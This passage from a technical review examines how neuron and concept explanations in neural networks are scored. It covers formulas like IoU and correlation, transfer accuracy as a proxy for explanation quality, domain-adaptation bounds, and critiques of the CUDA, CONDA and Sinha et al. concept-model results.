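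The problem largely disappears for common concepts. When Oikarinen and colleagues simulated units active on 10% of inputs, nearly every formula detected both kinds of damage, although recall still failed to detect extra labels and precision still failed to detect missing ones. But many of the units researchers most want to label are rarely active, and SAEs are designed to produce such features.

Rare concepts also make the scores harder to estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived how far a measured score can stray from the true one. For IoU, with probability 1 − δ, the error for every one of k candidate labels is at most

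√( ln(2k/δ) / 2m )

where m is the number of inputs on which the unit is active or the concept is present. With m = 100 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.14 for a single label but 0.23 for the best of 1,000, because a search through many labels gives more of them a chance to score well by luck. Getting the limit for 1,000 labels down to 0.05 takes about 2,100 relevant inputs. If only one input in 1,000 is relevant, that means more than two million inputs in total. These are worst-case limits and typical errors are smaller, but a label chosen from a long list on the basis of a few dozen relevant pictures deserves some suspicion.

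### Sampling mostly top activations

Correlation passes both tests when it uses all inputs or a uniform random sample. It fails the extra-labels test when half of the sample consists of the unit's strongest activations. Researchers often sample this way to save money, because a small random sample may not include any inputs that activate a rare unit.

In the best-known case, an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to write explanations for 300,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL and scored them by correlation on ten text excerpts, five with top activations and five random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". All five top excerpts contain "2000", so they fit the explanation. The score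 reveals the mistake only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences that fitted each explanation and checked whether these activated the neuron. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the explanation. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Random pairings of neurons and explanations had an F1 of 0, so the explanations did contain information. But among the 300 tested explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score did not indicate a better explanation.

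Oversampling is harmless if the formula corrects for it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) sampled inputs more often if they were likely to matter, then gave each input less weight the more they had oversampled it. They needed about a thirtieth as many human labels as uniform sampling would need for the same accuracy. This made it affordable to measure correlation over the whole range of activations with human raters, which they say nobody had done before.

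The team compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, and the best method had an average correlation of only 0.19. Some of the shortfall comes from the raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 pictures contain a concept, a rater with that error rate will correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The team reduced this problem by combining ratings with a model's estimates, but probably didn't remove it. Network Dissection was not among the five methods selected. In an earlier automated comparison, its labels averaged 0.12 and 0.03 on the two networks, against 0.24 and 0.30 for the best method. Its scores were probably low because Broden lacks concepts, such as animal species, that late layers of these networks respond to.

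### Units with a known function

The missing-labels and extra-labels tests damage a label artificially. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also tested the formulas on real alternative labels, using units whose function is known. For example, one unit in the last layer of an image classifier computes the score for "alarm clock", so "alarm clock" is its correct label. They scored every unit with every candidate label, ranked all the pairs, and again used AUPRC to measure how consistently the correct pairs placed above the incorrect ones. An AUPRC of 1 means that every correct pair outranked every incorrect one, and random guessing gives about 0.

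Averaged over ten sets of units and labels, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU and F1 0.81, and recall 0.67. IoU may score lower than correlation because thresholding activations to zeros and ones discards information. Precision scored 0.80, almost the same as IoU, even though it had failed the missing-labels test, so this ranking is stronger evidence for correlation than for IoU.

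The averages also depend on which wrong labels are among the candidates. On one image classifier with 1,000 specific classes as labels, recall scored 0.999. When the researchers added 400 broader categories, along with units for them, recall fell to 0.08, while correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. Recall can't reject labels that are too broad, such as "animal", but this lowers its score only when the candidates include such labels.

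Cosine similarity is sensitive to the average activation, which is a problem for scoring labels as well as for comparing SAE features. In a bird classifier, adding 1 to every activation of the concept units lowered the cosine similarity score from 0.90 to 0.04 but didn't change the other formulas' scores. The next layer of a network can cancel such a constant, so it isn't evidence about the unit's function. Correlation is safer because it subtracts the average first.

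### What a passing formula can miss

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. If two labels fit exactly the same test pictures, as "alarm clock" and "white background" could in the catalogue photos, their concept vectors are identical, and no formula of this kind can tell them apart without different pictures. Earlier work on the language model BERT found neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another.

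The formulas also measure only which inputs activate a unit, not how its activation changes the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model feature that is active on text about business competition. Amplifying it makes the model produce words about war. The label "business competition" could score well on every formula above, but it would mislead an engineer who amplified the feature to get more text about business. The inputs and outputs together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

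Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels against outputs by amplifying a feature, having the model write text, and asking another language model to use the label to pick that text out from two sets written with other features amplified. Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature generally did worse on this test than labels based on the words the feature promotes, but did better at predicting which inputs activate it. The differences were as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels based on both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

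Amplifying a feature everywhere may misrepresent its normal role, because it forces the feature on in texts where it would be inactive. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore measures the feature's effect on the output only in contexts where the feature is already active, and looks for a description of the form "in context X, this feature promotes Y".

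## What does accuracy in a new domain say about an explanation?

The concept "has wings" applies to both a photograph and a pencil sketch of a crow, although the two pictures share few pixels. A model that recognises birds by their wings should therefore still recognise many of them when sketches replace the photographs, but one that relies on the blue sky behind the bird will fail because the sketches have no blue sky. This is the argument for using transfer accuracy as a proxy for explanation quality, as Sinha and colleagues did. In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) call it a central premise of concept bottleneck models that predictions should vary less with unimportant changes to the input.

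Using transfer accuracy as a proxy means inferring good concepts from good transfer, which is a much weaker inference than expecting good concepts to produce good transfer. A model can do well on sketches for reasons unrelated to its concepts, and a correct explanation can belong to a model that transfers badly. For the network that learned alarm clocks from catalogue photos, "white background" was a faithful explanation, but that network would fail to recognize an alarm clock in a bedroom.

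Transfer accuracy makes sense as a proxy for the quality of an explanation only when the model's predictions pass through the concepts. It is no evidence about explanations extracted after training, because the network gets the same score on sketches whether an analyst labels one of its features "has wings" or "made of brass".

### How much target data the model gets

The meaning of transfer accuracy also depends on what the model had already learned about the target domain. In domain generalization, the model gets no target data, so anything it has learned about sketches must come from the source domain or from earlier training. In unsupervised domain adaptation, it gets target pictures without labels. Other methods use a few or many labelled target pictures.

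With enough target labels, transfer accuracy becomes ordinary accuracy. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out that a learner with labelled target data can always rely on that data alone. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on adapting robot models, describes the transition. Suppose training gives target errors a weight of α and source errors a weight of 1 − α. As target labels accumulate, the best α moves towards 1, and the difference between the domains gradually stops mattering, even though it is as large as before.

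### A limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on source data will do well on target data. Their answer for problems with two classes is an upper limit on the target error:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the classifier, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates in the source and target domains.

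The distance d(S, T) depends on the family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of photographs and some fraction of sketches, and d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between these fractions for any pair. If two classifiers agree on every photograph but disagree on 60% of sketches, d is at least 1.2. Because the two perform identically on photographs, training on photographs may well produce the one that is worse on sketches.

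The best joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. It is large when no single classifier works well in both domains, for example because people label a drawing of an object differently from a photograph of it.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. The error rate of h on sketches is at most the error rate of h* on sketches plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher than the rate on photographs. On photographs, the two can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the three terms.

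To estimate the distance, researchers train another classifier to tell source pictures from target pictures. If its error rate is e, then d is about 2(1 − 2e). A classifier that guesses has an error rate of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. If the classifier tells photographs from sketches with an error rate of 0.1, d is 1.6 and the upper limit on the target error is at least 80%. That limit is useless as a guarantee, since guessing between two classes gives 50% error.

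The best joint error is even harder to measure, because it requires target labels. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) stress in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that successful adaptation depends on how similar the two domains are, and they study which assumptions about that similarity are needed. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a different benchmark that does not involve unobserved labels.

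The distance can still be a useful warning sign. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for concepts such as "striped" on four kinds of artificial image and tested them on the others. The estimated distance had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the detectors' errors, and it can be computed without concept labels from the target domain.

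### The limit for concept models

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, derived a version for models that predict through concepts:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S^c(h) + ½ d(S^c, T) + λ^c + R · E_S‖ĉ − c‖

The superscript c means that the source domain's concepts are the correct ones instead of the model's predictions. The new term at the end accounts for this substitution. It is the distance between the predicted concept values ĉ and the correct values c, averaged over the source pictures and multiplied by a constant R. R is large if small changes in the concepts sharply change the class prediction. Xu and colleagues prove that R is finite but don't estimate it, so the formula shows what to reduce in training but not how large the error will be.

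The new term counts concept errors in the source domain, where the concept labels are, but puts no limit on concept errors in the target domain, where a user would read the explanation. The formula also can't be used to tell whether a concept model transfers better than a black-box model, whose predictions don't pass through named concepts.

### Birds on the wrong background

Xu and colleagues used their formula to design a training method called CUDA. One network turns each picture into concept predictions and a vector for each concept, and a second predicts the class from the vectors. A third, the discriminator, is trained to predict from the vectors whether the picture came from the source or the target domain. The first network is trained to predict the source labels and to make the discriminator fail, which makes the concept vectors from the two domains more similar. CUDA needs concept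 and class labels for the source pictures but none for the target pictures.

The main test used bird pictures. In the source domain, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water. In the target domain, the backgrounds are the other way round. The researchers set three tasks:

- Waterbirds-2 asks only whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird.
- Waterbirds-200 uses the same pictures but asks for one of 200 species.
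- Waterbirds-CUB also asks for the species, but its source pictures are the ordinary bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used.

Existing concept models reached about 80% on ordinary bird pictures but only about 66% when the backgrounds changed. The table gives target-domain results in percent. F1 does not count concepts correctly marked as absent.

| Task | Model | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Class accuracy |
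|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2 | concept bottleneck | 93.6 | 83.9 | 74.8 |
| | concept embedding | 94.1 | 81.7 | 70.3 |
| | CUDA | 94.6 | 85.0 | 92.9 |
| Waterbirds-200 | concept bottleneck | 93.5 | 83.1 | 63.9 |
| | concept embedding | 93.7 | 81.2 | 62.3 |
| | CUDA | 95.2 | 85.1 | 75.9 |
| Waterbirds-CUB | concept bottleneck | 93.4 | 82.1 | 63.9 |
| | concept embedding | 93.6 | 80.1 | 66.5 |
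| | CUDA | 94.6 | 82.8 | 74.7 |

On Waterbirds-2, CUDA's class accuracy was 18 points higher than the concept bottleneck model's, but its concept accuracy was only one point higher. The concept embedding model had better concept accuracy than the bottleneck model but worse class accuracy. So class accuracy in a new domain doesn't reliably show whether the concepts are right. CUDA may have corrected a few concepts that matter a lot for the class, or its concept vectors may leak extra information about the class, but these scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

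Concept and class accuracy rose together on handwritten digits. When the task moved from plain digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, the bottleneck model got 86% of concepts and 50% of classes right, compared with 99% and 95% for CUDA. But the concepts were shapes such as "ring" and "top line", and the digit largely determines which shapes are present. A model that recognises more digits can therefore get more of these concepts right without detecting the shapes themselves.

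Tests on skin photographs show that accuracy can be misleading for rare concepts. Xu and colleagues treated groups of skin tones as domains and used 48 concepts chosen by dermatologists. The bottleneck model's concept accuracy was 92% to 94%, but its F1 was only 52% to 56%. This gap suggests that most concepts are absent from most pictures. The model's class accuracy was also the same in every training run, although its concept predictions varied, which is what would happen if it always chose the most common class.

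### When matching the domains does harm

Making the two domains look alike reduces the distance d, but it can increase the best joint error. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with points on a line. Source points lie between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if above −½. Target points lie between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if below 1½. One simple rule, "class 1 between −½ and 1½", classifies every point correctly in both domains.

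If we move every source point up by 1 and every target point down by 1, both domains cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so the distance between them is zero. But class 1 now contains the source points above ½ and the target points below ½. A classifier that is right about a source point is wrong about a target point in the same place, and vice versa, so its two error rates add up to 100%. Training could therefore match the domains perfectly and reach zero source error while every target prediction was wrong.

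Forced matching also does harm when the classes have different frequencies. Suppose waterbirds make up 50% of the source pictures and 90% of the target pictures. If a model's internal vectors have exactly the same distribution in both domains, it must predict "waterbird" equally often in both. Its source and target errors then add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result:

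ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_vectors)²

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula applies when the labels differ at least as much as the vectors do. For the waterbird example it gives only about 7%, and the researchers note that their limit isn't always the tightest possible. But the limit also covers partial matching and doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

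In experiments on three collections of digit pictures in which the digits have different frequencies, accuracy in the target domain rose quickly in the first few iterations of training and then slowly declined, while accuracy in the source domain kept improving. A transfer score therefore depends partly on when training stopped, and it is hard to choose when to stop without target labels.

The same reasoning applies to concept frequencies, which is why Xu and colleagues relax the matching. In their example, brown is the primary colour of 19% of birds in the source domain and 17% in the target domain. A perfect match would force the model to predict brown equally often in both, so its error rates in the two domains would add up to at least two percentage points. That is a small error for one concept, but a model with over a hundred concepts may make similar errors on many of them.

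CUDA relaxes the alignment between domains by no longer pushing them together once the discriminator's loss reaches a threshold. A discriminator that can only guess which domain an example came from has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, so a threshold below that leaves some difference between the domains. Five of the nine tasks, including both tasks with 200 bird species, used a threshold of 0.7, which means no relaxation under the paper's own theory. An imperfect discriminator's loss can exceed 0.693, so the threshold may have had some effect in practice, but relaxation probably explains little of CUDA's success on those five tasks.

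### Adapting after deployment

Choi and colleagues studied a harder setting, in which a trained concept model is applied to unlabelled target pictures and the source pictures are no longer available. Their concept models use a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. The researchers compared these models with two black-box classifiers that use the same foundation model. The zero-shot classifier compares a picture with written class names and needs no further training. The linear probe learns the classes from the source pictures.

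Their method, CONDA, begins by giving each target picture a provisional label from whichever of these two black-box classifiers is more confident. It then makes three adjustments:

1. It shifts the concept vectors so that the concept scores for each class resemble those in the source domain. This requires stored averages and covariances from the source, though not the pictures.
2. It retrains the layer that turns concept scores into classes, using the provisional labels.
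3. It adds a few new concepts in case the original set was incomplete.

The table shows accuracy in the target domain, averaged over classes, for concept models built by three different methods.

| Target data | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Three concept models before CONDA | The same models after CONDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corrupted pictures | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6, 89.8, 81.2 | 84.4, 85.1, 84.6 |
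| CIFAR-100 with corrupted pictures | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5, 72.3, 52.2 | 53.9, 70.8, 54.8 |
| Waterbirds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0, 45.0, 46.2 | 60.7, 61.1, 62.7 |
| Metashift, with changed surroundings | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5, 90.5, 83.7 | 93.7, 93.8, 93.9 |
| Camelyon17, medical images from other hospitals | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7, 95.0, 91.8 | 91.2, 92.5, 93.2 |

The Waterbirds results contradict the argument from transfer. All three concept models scored at least 97% in the source domain, roughly matching or beating the linear probe, but did worse than the probe in the target domain. On Metashift, all three did better than the probe, so passing predictions through concepts doesn't reliably make them more robust.

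After adaptation, the three models' scores were close together in four of the five rows, and close to the better of the two black-box classifiers. The provisional labels probably explain this. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Camelyon17, one concept model had scored higher than both black-box classifiers before adaptation, and CONDA lowered its score. When Xu and colleagues tried CONDA on the 200-species task, the zero-shot classifier got 1.9% right and the adapted model 0.8%. An adapted model's transfer accuracy may therefore reflect the quality of its provisional labels more than the quality of its concepts.

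Adaptation also changed the explanations. Before adaptation on Waterbirds, land concepts counted towards "landbird" and water concepts towards "waterbird". Afterwards, some land concepts counted towards "waterbird". This accurately describes the adapted model, because the target domain shows waterbirds on land, and Choi and colleagues regard it as a sensible adjustment. But land backgrounds are no better a reason than water backgrounds for calling something a waterbird, and relying on them would fail as soon as the backgrounds changed back. The original concept set contained nothing about the birds themselves. CONDA added five concepts, and automatic labelling identified three of them as feathers, wings and beak, which is more encouraging.

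### Comparing with a matched black box

A concept model's transfer accuracy depends on its pretraining, its architecture, the method of adaptation and the labels it received. The concepts deserve credit only for what is left after a black-box model gets the same advantages:

gain from concepts = A_T(concept model | P, N, L, D) − A_T(black box | P, N, L, D)

A_T is accuracy in the target domain. P is the pretraining, N the network architecture apart from the concept layer, L the adaptation loss (the part of the training objective that deals with the new domain), and D the data, including any target labels. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a concept model scores 80% on sketches.

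| Black-box model | Accuracy on sketches | Apparent gain from concepts |
|---|---|---|
| small network trained on the photographs | 58% | 22 points |
| with the concept model's pretraining and architecture | 70% | 10 points |
| also with its adaptation loss | 76% | 4 points |
| also with its ten target labels per class | 79% | 1 point |

A paper that reported only the first comparison would credit the concepts with 22 points, when they account for one.

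Xu and colleagues ran a partly controlled comparison. They compared CUDA with five black-box adaptation methods that used the same pretrained network and the same unlabelled target pictures, but each method had its own adaptation loss and none of the five received concept labels. The table compares CUDA with the best of the five on each task.

| Task | CUDA | Best black box | Difference in points |
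|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2 | 92.9 | 56.0 | 37 |
| Waterbirds-200 | 75.9 | 79.9 | −4 |
| Waterbirds-CUB | 74.7 | 79.5 | −5 |
| plain digits to coloured backgrounds | 95.2 | 66.0 | 29 |
| house numbers to handwritten digits | 82.5 | 80.2 | 2 |
| handwritten digits to postal digits | 96.0 | 95.0 | 1 |
| skin, lightest to medium tones | 78.8 | 76.3 | 3 |
| skin, medium to darkest tones | 80.6 | 80.3 | 0 |
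| skin, medium to lightest tones | 76.5 | 75.0 | 1 |

CUDA leads by a wide margin on two tasks, leads slightly or not at all on five, and trails on two. On the bird tasks, it averages 81% accuracy, against 68% for the best black-box method, but this 13-point advantage comes entirely from Waterbirds-2.

Much of that result comes from the labels. Waterbirds-2 and Waterbirds-200 contain the same pictures, and a black-box method called GH++ named the right species for 80% of them. Looking up whether each predicted species is a landbird or a waterbird would therefore give at least 80% accuracy on Waterbirds-2, where GH++ scored 46% when trained on the two broad labels. A model trained on only two labels can easily use the background as a shortcut. Concept labels such as wing colour discourage this, but so do species labels, which explain nothing. A fair comparison would give the black box equally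 detailed labels, and CUDA's lead would then be at most 13 points.

Another way to match the labels is to train the black box to learn the concepts too, without basing its class predictions on them. Xu and colleagues did this by adding a concept layer to a standard adaptation model. It scored 67%, 64% and 61% on the three bird tasks, well below CUDA, so the design of the concept layer probably matters. But the same model is a weak baseline, since GH++ beat it by 16 and 19 points on the two species tasks without using any concept labels.

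A classifier trained on labels from the new domain can be accurate even when the concepts it uses are often wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed this with artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. They trained concept detectors on very different pictures, such as abstract patterns. The detectors were 98% accurate on pictures of that kind but only 77% accurate on the objects. The researchers then trained a final classifier on the detectors' outputs, using labelled pictures of the objects, and it got every class right because it had learned to make use of wrong concept values. When they replaced it with a fixed rule that would have been perfect with correct concepts, accuracy fell to 21%.

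The fixed rule is a stricter test because it can't compensate for bad concepts, though it doesn't simply measure concept accuracy. Detectors trained on pictures more like the targets had a concept accuracy of only 70%, yet the fixed rule reached 99% accuracy with them. Their concept vectors pointed in almost exactly the right direction (cosine similarity 0.97), so the low concept accuracy probably came from the threshold for counting a concept as present.

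## What happened when overlap and transfer were measured on the same models?

In 2024, Sinha and colleagues reported same-class overlap and transfer accuracy for seven concept models, three of which were versions of their own method. The full version scored at or near the top on both. But the two scores responded to different parts of the training, and some models scored close to 1 on overlap while getting most pictures wrong. If both scores reflected the quality of an explanation, models that did well on one should tend to do well on the other.

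### The networks

The method extends the self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, usually called SENN. It has five parts:

- The concept network F turns a picture x into one activation per concept.
- The relevance network H turns the same picture into one relevance score per concept.
- The aggregation network A predicts the class from the activations multiplied by their relevance scores.
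- The selection network T predicts the class from the activations alone.
- The decoder G tries to rebuild the picture from the activations.

For pictures of objects, F and H are each a ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers, pretrained on a large photo collection. A and T are much smaller, with two and three layers. The prediction is a weighted sum:

ŷ = ω₁ A(F(x) ⊙ H(x)) + ω₂ T(F(x))

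Here ⊙ multiplies each activation by its own relevance score. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2 for objects, and 0.5 each for digits.

The selection network is meant to make F learn concepts that matter for the prediction, but it also makes the explanation harder to read. Unlike in the original SENN, a concept also affects the prediction through T, which ignores the relevance scores, and for digits that route has half the weight. In their 2025 survey, Sinha and Zhang listed the model among designs with a "side channel" to the prediction and wrote that the effect of such channels on interpretability still needs study.

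### The losses

A loss is a quantity that training is meant to reduce. The network has the usual loss that penalizes wrong class predictions, and the reconstruction and total-activation terms described earlier. Three other losses shape the concepts.

The contrastive loss compares a picture with altered copies of itself and of other pictures. The alterations are strong ones, such as cropping and changing the colours. Let e be the concept activations of the original picture, e⁺ those of an altered copy, e⁻ those of altered copies of a different picture, and s a measure of similarity. Then:

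L_contrast = −log [ exp(s(e, e⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(e, e⁻)/τ) ]

The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when a picture keeps its concepts after the alterations and those concepts differ from those of other pictures. The hope is that concepts that survive a change of colour will also survive the change from a painting to a photograph.

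The prototype loss pulls each picture towards a typical list of activations for its class. This "prototype" is an average, unlike the prototype pictures that people look at to name a concept. For class c it is:

C_c = μ × (average activations of source pictures) + (1 − μ) × (average activations of target pictures)

Sinha and colleagues made a prototype for each class by averaging the activations of five source pictures and one target picture, and recomputed it after each training step. The loss is the mean squared difference between a picture's activations and its class prototype. Since both domains share one prototype per class, paintings and photographs of alarm clocks should end up with similar concepts.

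The same-class loss rewards similar activations for two pictures of the same class in the same domain:

L_same = −s(F(xᵢ), F(xⱼ)) for pictures i and j of the same class

The paper prints this without the minus sign. Taken literally, that would push pictures of the same class apart, so it is presumably a slip. The full objective is:

L = L_class + L_reconstruct + β (L_contrast + 0.1 L_prototype + 0.1 L_same)

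with β = 1 for digits and 0.5 for objects.

### The data and the rivals

The tests covered 27 transfers from one domain to another, in four groups of datasets:

- The digit group has six transfers between MNIST (handwritten digits), USPS (digits from US mail) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).
- VisDA has two transfers, between computer-rendered and real pictures in 12 classes such as aeroplane, car and train.
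- DomainNet has seven transfers between photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches in 126 classes.
- Office-Home has 12 transfers between art, clip art, product pictures and photographs in 65 classes.

The models got some labelled target pictures, although the captions call this "domain generalization". The setting follows *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Source Label Adaptation* (Yu and Lin, 2023), in which a model trains on all the source pictures plus three labelled target pictures per class. On Office-Home, that makes 195 labelled target pictures.

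The plain network is a ResNet-34 without concepts, trained on the same labels. In all 19 transfers on Office-Home and DomainNet, its scores match those Yu and Lin had already published, so Sinha and colleagues probably took the scores from Yu and Lin.

The researchers trained four rival concept models themselves. SENN's penalty on abrupt changes in relevance is slow to compute for a large network, so they applied it only every tenth step. DiSENN is a variant of SENN with a different kind of autoencoder. UnsupCBM mixes known and unknown concepts, and they used the class labels as the known ones.

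*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the fourth rival, BotCL. It detects each concept in a particular region of the picture and feeds the activations to a single linear layer. It also has a contrastive loss, but this one uses class labels. To compare two pictures, BotCL rescales their activations so that an absent concept counts as −1 and a present one as +1, then multiplies them concept by concept and adds up the results. With ten concepts, two pictures that agree on nine score 9 − 1 = 8. The loss is then almost zero if they belong to the same class, and about 8 if they don't. So BotCL is also trained for something close to same-class overlap.

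### Transfer accuracy

The table shows average percent accuracy in the target domain. The base network is Sinha and colleagues' design without the contrastive, prototype and same-class losses.

| Datasets | Plain network | Base network | Full method | Transfers where the full method beats the plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.2 | 66.1 | 67.3 | 9 of 12 |
| DomainNet | 60.0 | 58.3 | 60.7 | 4 of 7, with 1 tie |
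| VisDA | 64.6 | 64.4 | 67.9 | 2 of 2 |
| digits | 52.3 | 48.7 | 58.3 | 6 of 6 |

On Office-Home, the gain over the plain network is 1.1 points, and most of it comes from the three transfers into clip art, which improved by 4.7, 4.5 and 1.6 points. The other nine transfers improved by about 0.2 on average. The tables don't show how much scores varied between training runs, so it is hard to tell whether 0.2 is more than noise.

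When Yu and Lin gave the plain network three labelled target pictures per class instead of one, its average accuracy on Office-Home rose from 63.8% to 66.2%. This 2.4-point gain was about twice the 1.1 points gained with the full method.

Sinha and colleagues treat the plain network's accuracy as an indication of the best an explainable model could achieve. But black-box methods can do far better with the same pretrained architecture. The best one in Yu and Lin's comparison averaged 76.3% on Office-Home and 76.9% on DomainNet. That method also used unlabelled target pictures, so the comparison with the concept model isn't fair, but it does show that 66.2% is not the upper limit.

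The base network has the concept layer, the relevance scores and the selection network, yet it did no better than the plain network on any of the four groups. The improvement came only when the extra losses were added, and those losses don't require concepts. Someone could apply them to the last hidden layer of a plain network, which would be the matched black-box comparison described in the previous section. Sinha and colleagues didn't include that comparison, so the gain may have little to do with explaining predictions through concepts.

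### Same-class overlap

Two headings in the paper's overlap table appear to be swapped. The columns under "DomainNet" include art, which is an Office-Home domain, and those under "OfficeHome" include sketches, which only DomainNet has. For the figures below, this report identifies each dataset by its domains instead of its heading. The overlap figures are averages over the four target domains of Office-Home, and the accuracy figures are averages over the 12 transfers.

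| Model | Same-class overlap | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiSENN | 0.21 | 62.5 |
| SENN | 0.25 | 65.6 |
| UnsupCBM | 0.25 | 66.2 |
| BotCL | 0.53 | 64.9 |
| base network | 0.44 | 66.1 |
| base network with the prototype loss | 0.53 | 65.6 |
| full method | 0.53 | 67.3 |

Three models have the same average overlap, but their transfer accuracy ranges from 64.9% to 67.3%. UnsupCBM has less than half their overlap but transfers better than two of them.

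On Office-Home, adding the prototype loss to the base network raised overlap from 0.44 to 0.53 but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The same-class loss was probably added at the same time, though the paper isn't explicit about this. Adding the contrastive loss as well raised accuracy by 1.6 points but did not change average overlap.

In the main overlap table from Sinha and colleagues, their method scores higher than BotCL in five of the 11 columns, the same in four and lower in two. They write that it has higher overlap in most settings, but no difference is larger than 0.02, so the two methods are better described as tied. Both score far higher than SENN because they are trained for similar concepts within a class and SENN isn't. The researchers say they expected high scores for this reason, so the scores mainly show that the training worked.

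It is also unclear how far 0.53 is above chance, because Sinha and colleagues don't state the activation level at which a concept counts as present, or how many concepts a typical picture has. An extra column in the table would have settled this. On Office-Home, pictures with about 45 random concepts each would also have an average overlap of 0.53.

### High overlap with wrong answers

The two scores come apart most clearly on digits, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

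| Target | Model | Same-class overlap | Accuracy from each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SENN | 0.81 | 73% from USPS, 92% from SVHN |
| MNIST | BotCL | 0.93 | 17% from USPS, 38% from SVHN |
| MNIST | full method | 0.94 | 81% from USPS, 95% from SVHN |
| SVHN | SENN | 0.61 | 11% from MNIST, 9% from USPS |
| SVHN | BotCL | 0.89 | 14% from MNIST, 12% from USPS |
| SVHN | full method | 0.89 | 23% from MNIST, 20% from USPS |

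With MNIST as the target, BotCL and the full method have almost the same overlap, but the full method classifies most digits correctly, while BotCL gets most of them wrong. SENN has lower overlap than BotCL but is far more accurate. BotCL's overlap of 0.93 is an average over the two sources, and overlap cannot exceed 1, so BotCL had an overlap of at least 0.86 even on the transfer where it classified only 17% of the digits correctly.

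Those accuracy scores may understate BotCL's performance. Wang and colleagues report 98% on MNIST when the model also trains on MNIST, and Sinha and colleagues had to alter the small digit network to fit BotCL into it. The adapted version may have trained badly, which would strengthen the point about overlap, because the problem did not show up in the overlap scores.

The full method has the same problem when house numbers are the target. It gets about four out of five digits wrong, yet its overlap is 0.89.

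High overlap can occur with low accuracy because a network can assign the same concepts to two pictures of a 7 and misclassify both in the same way. It might assign similar concepts to most house numbers, so that a 7 would also share its concepts with a 3. Measuring overlap between different classes would show whether this happens, but Sinha and colleagues report only overlap within classes.

### Too much agreement

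Sinha and colleagues also varied the weight of the prototype loss on Office-Home. They measured transfer accuracy and how far the concept activations of target pictures were from the prototypes.

| Weight of the prototype loss | Average distance | Average accuracy | Distance, art to clip art | Accuracy, art to clip art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 66.1 | 1.8 | 53.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 67.4 | 0.32 | 58.7 |
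| 1 | 0.01 | 64.6 | 0.01 | 54.0 |

A moderate weight gave the best accuracy. Raising the weight to 1 brought the pictures almost exactly onto the prototypes, but accuracy fell in all 12 transfers. From art to clip art, it fell from 58.7% to 54.0%, the same as the plain network's score. Xu and colleagues later designed their relaxed alignment to avoid the same kind of harm.

The table doesn't include overlap, but overlap was probably close to its maximum when accuracy was lowest. Two pictures that each lie within 0.01 of the same prototype lie within 0.02 of each other, so they would have nearly the same set of concepts at most thresholds.

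A distance of 0.01 is odd alongside an accuracy of 54%. If every clip art picture lay that close to its class prototype, and the prototypes were well separated, a classifier could find the right class by choosing the nearest prototype. Either the prototypes of different classes had moved close together, or the distances come from pictures whose labels the network had seen in training. In the first case, a strong prototype loss would have made the concepts agree by removing the differences between classes.

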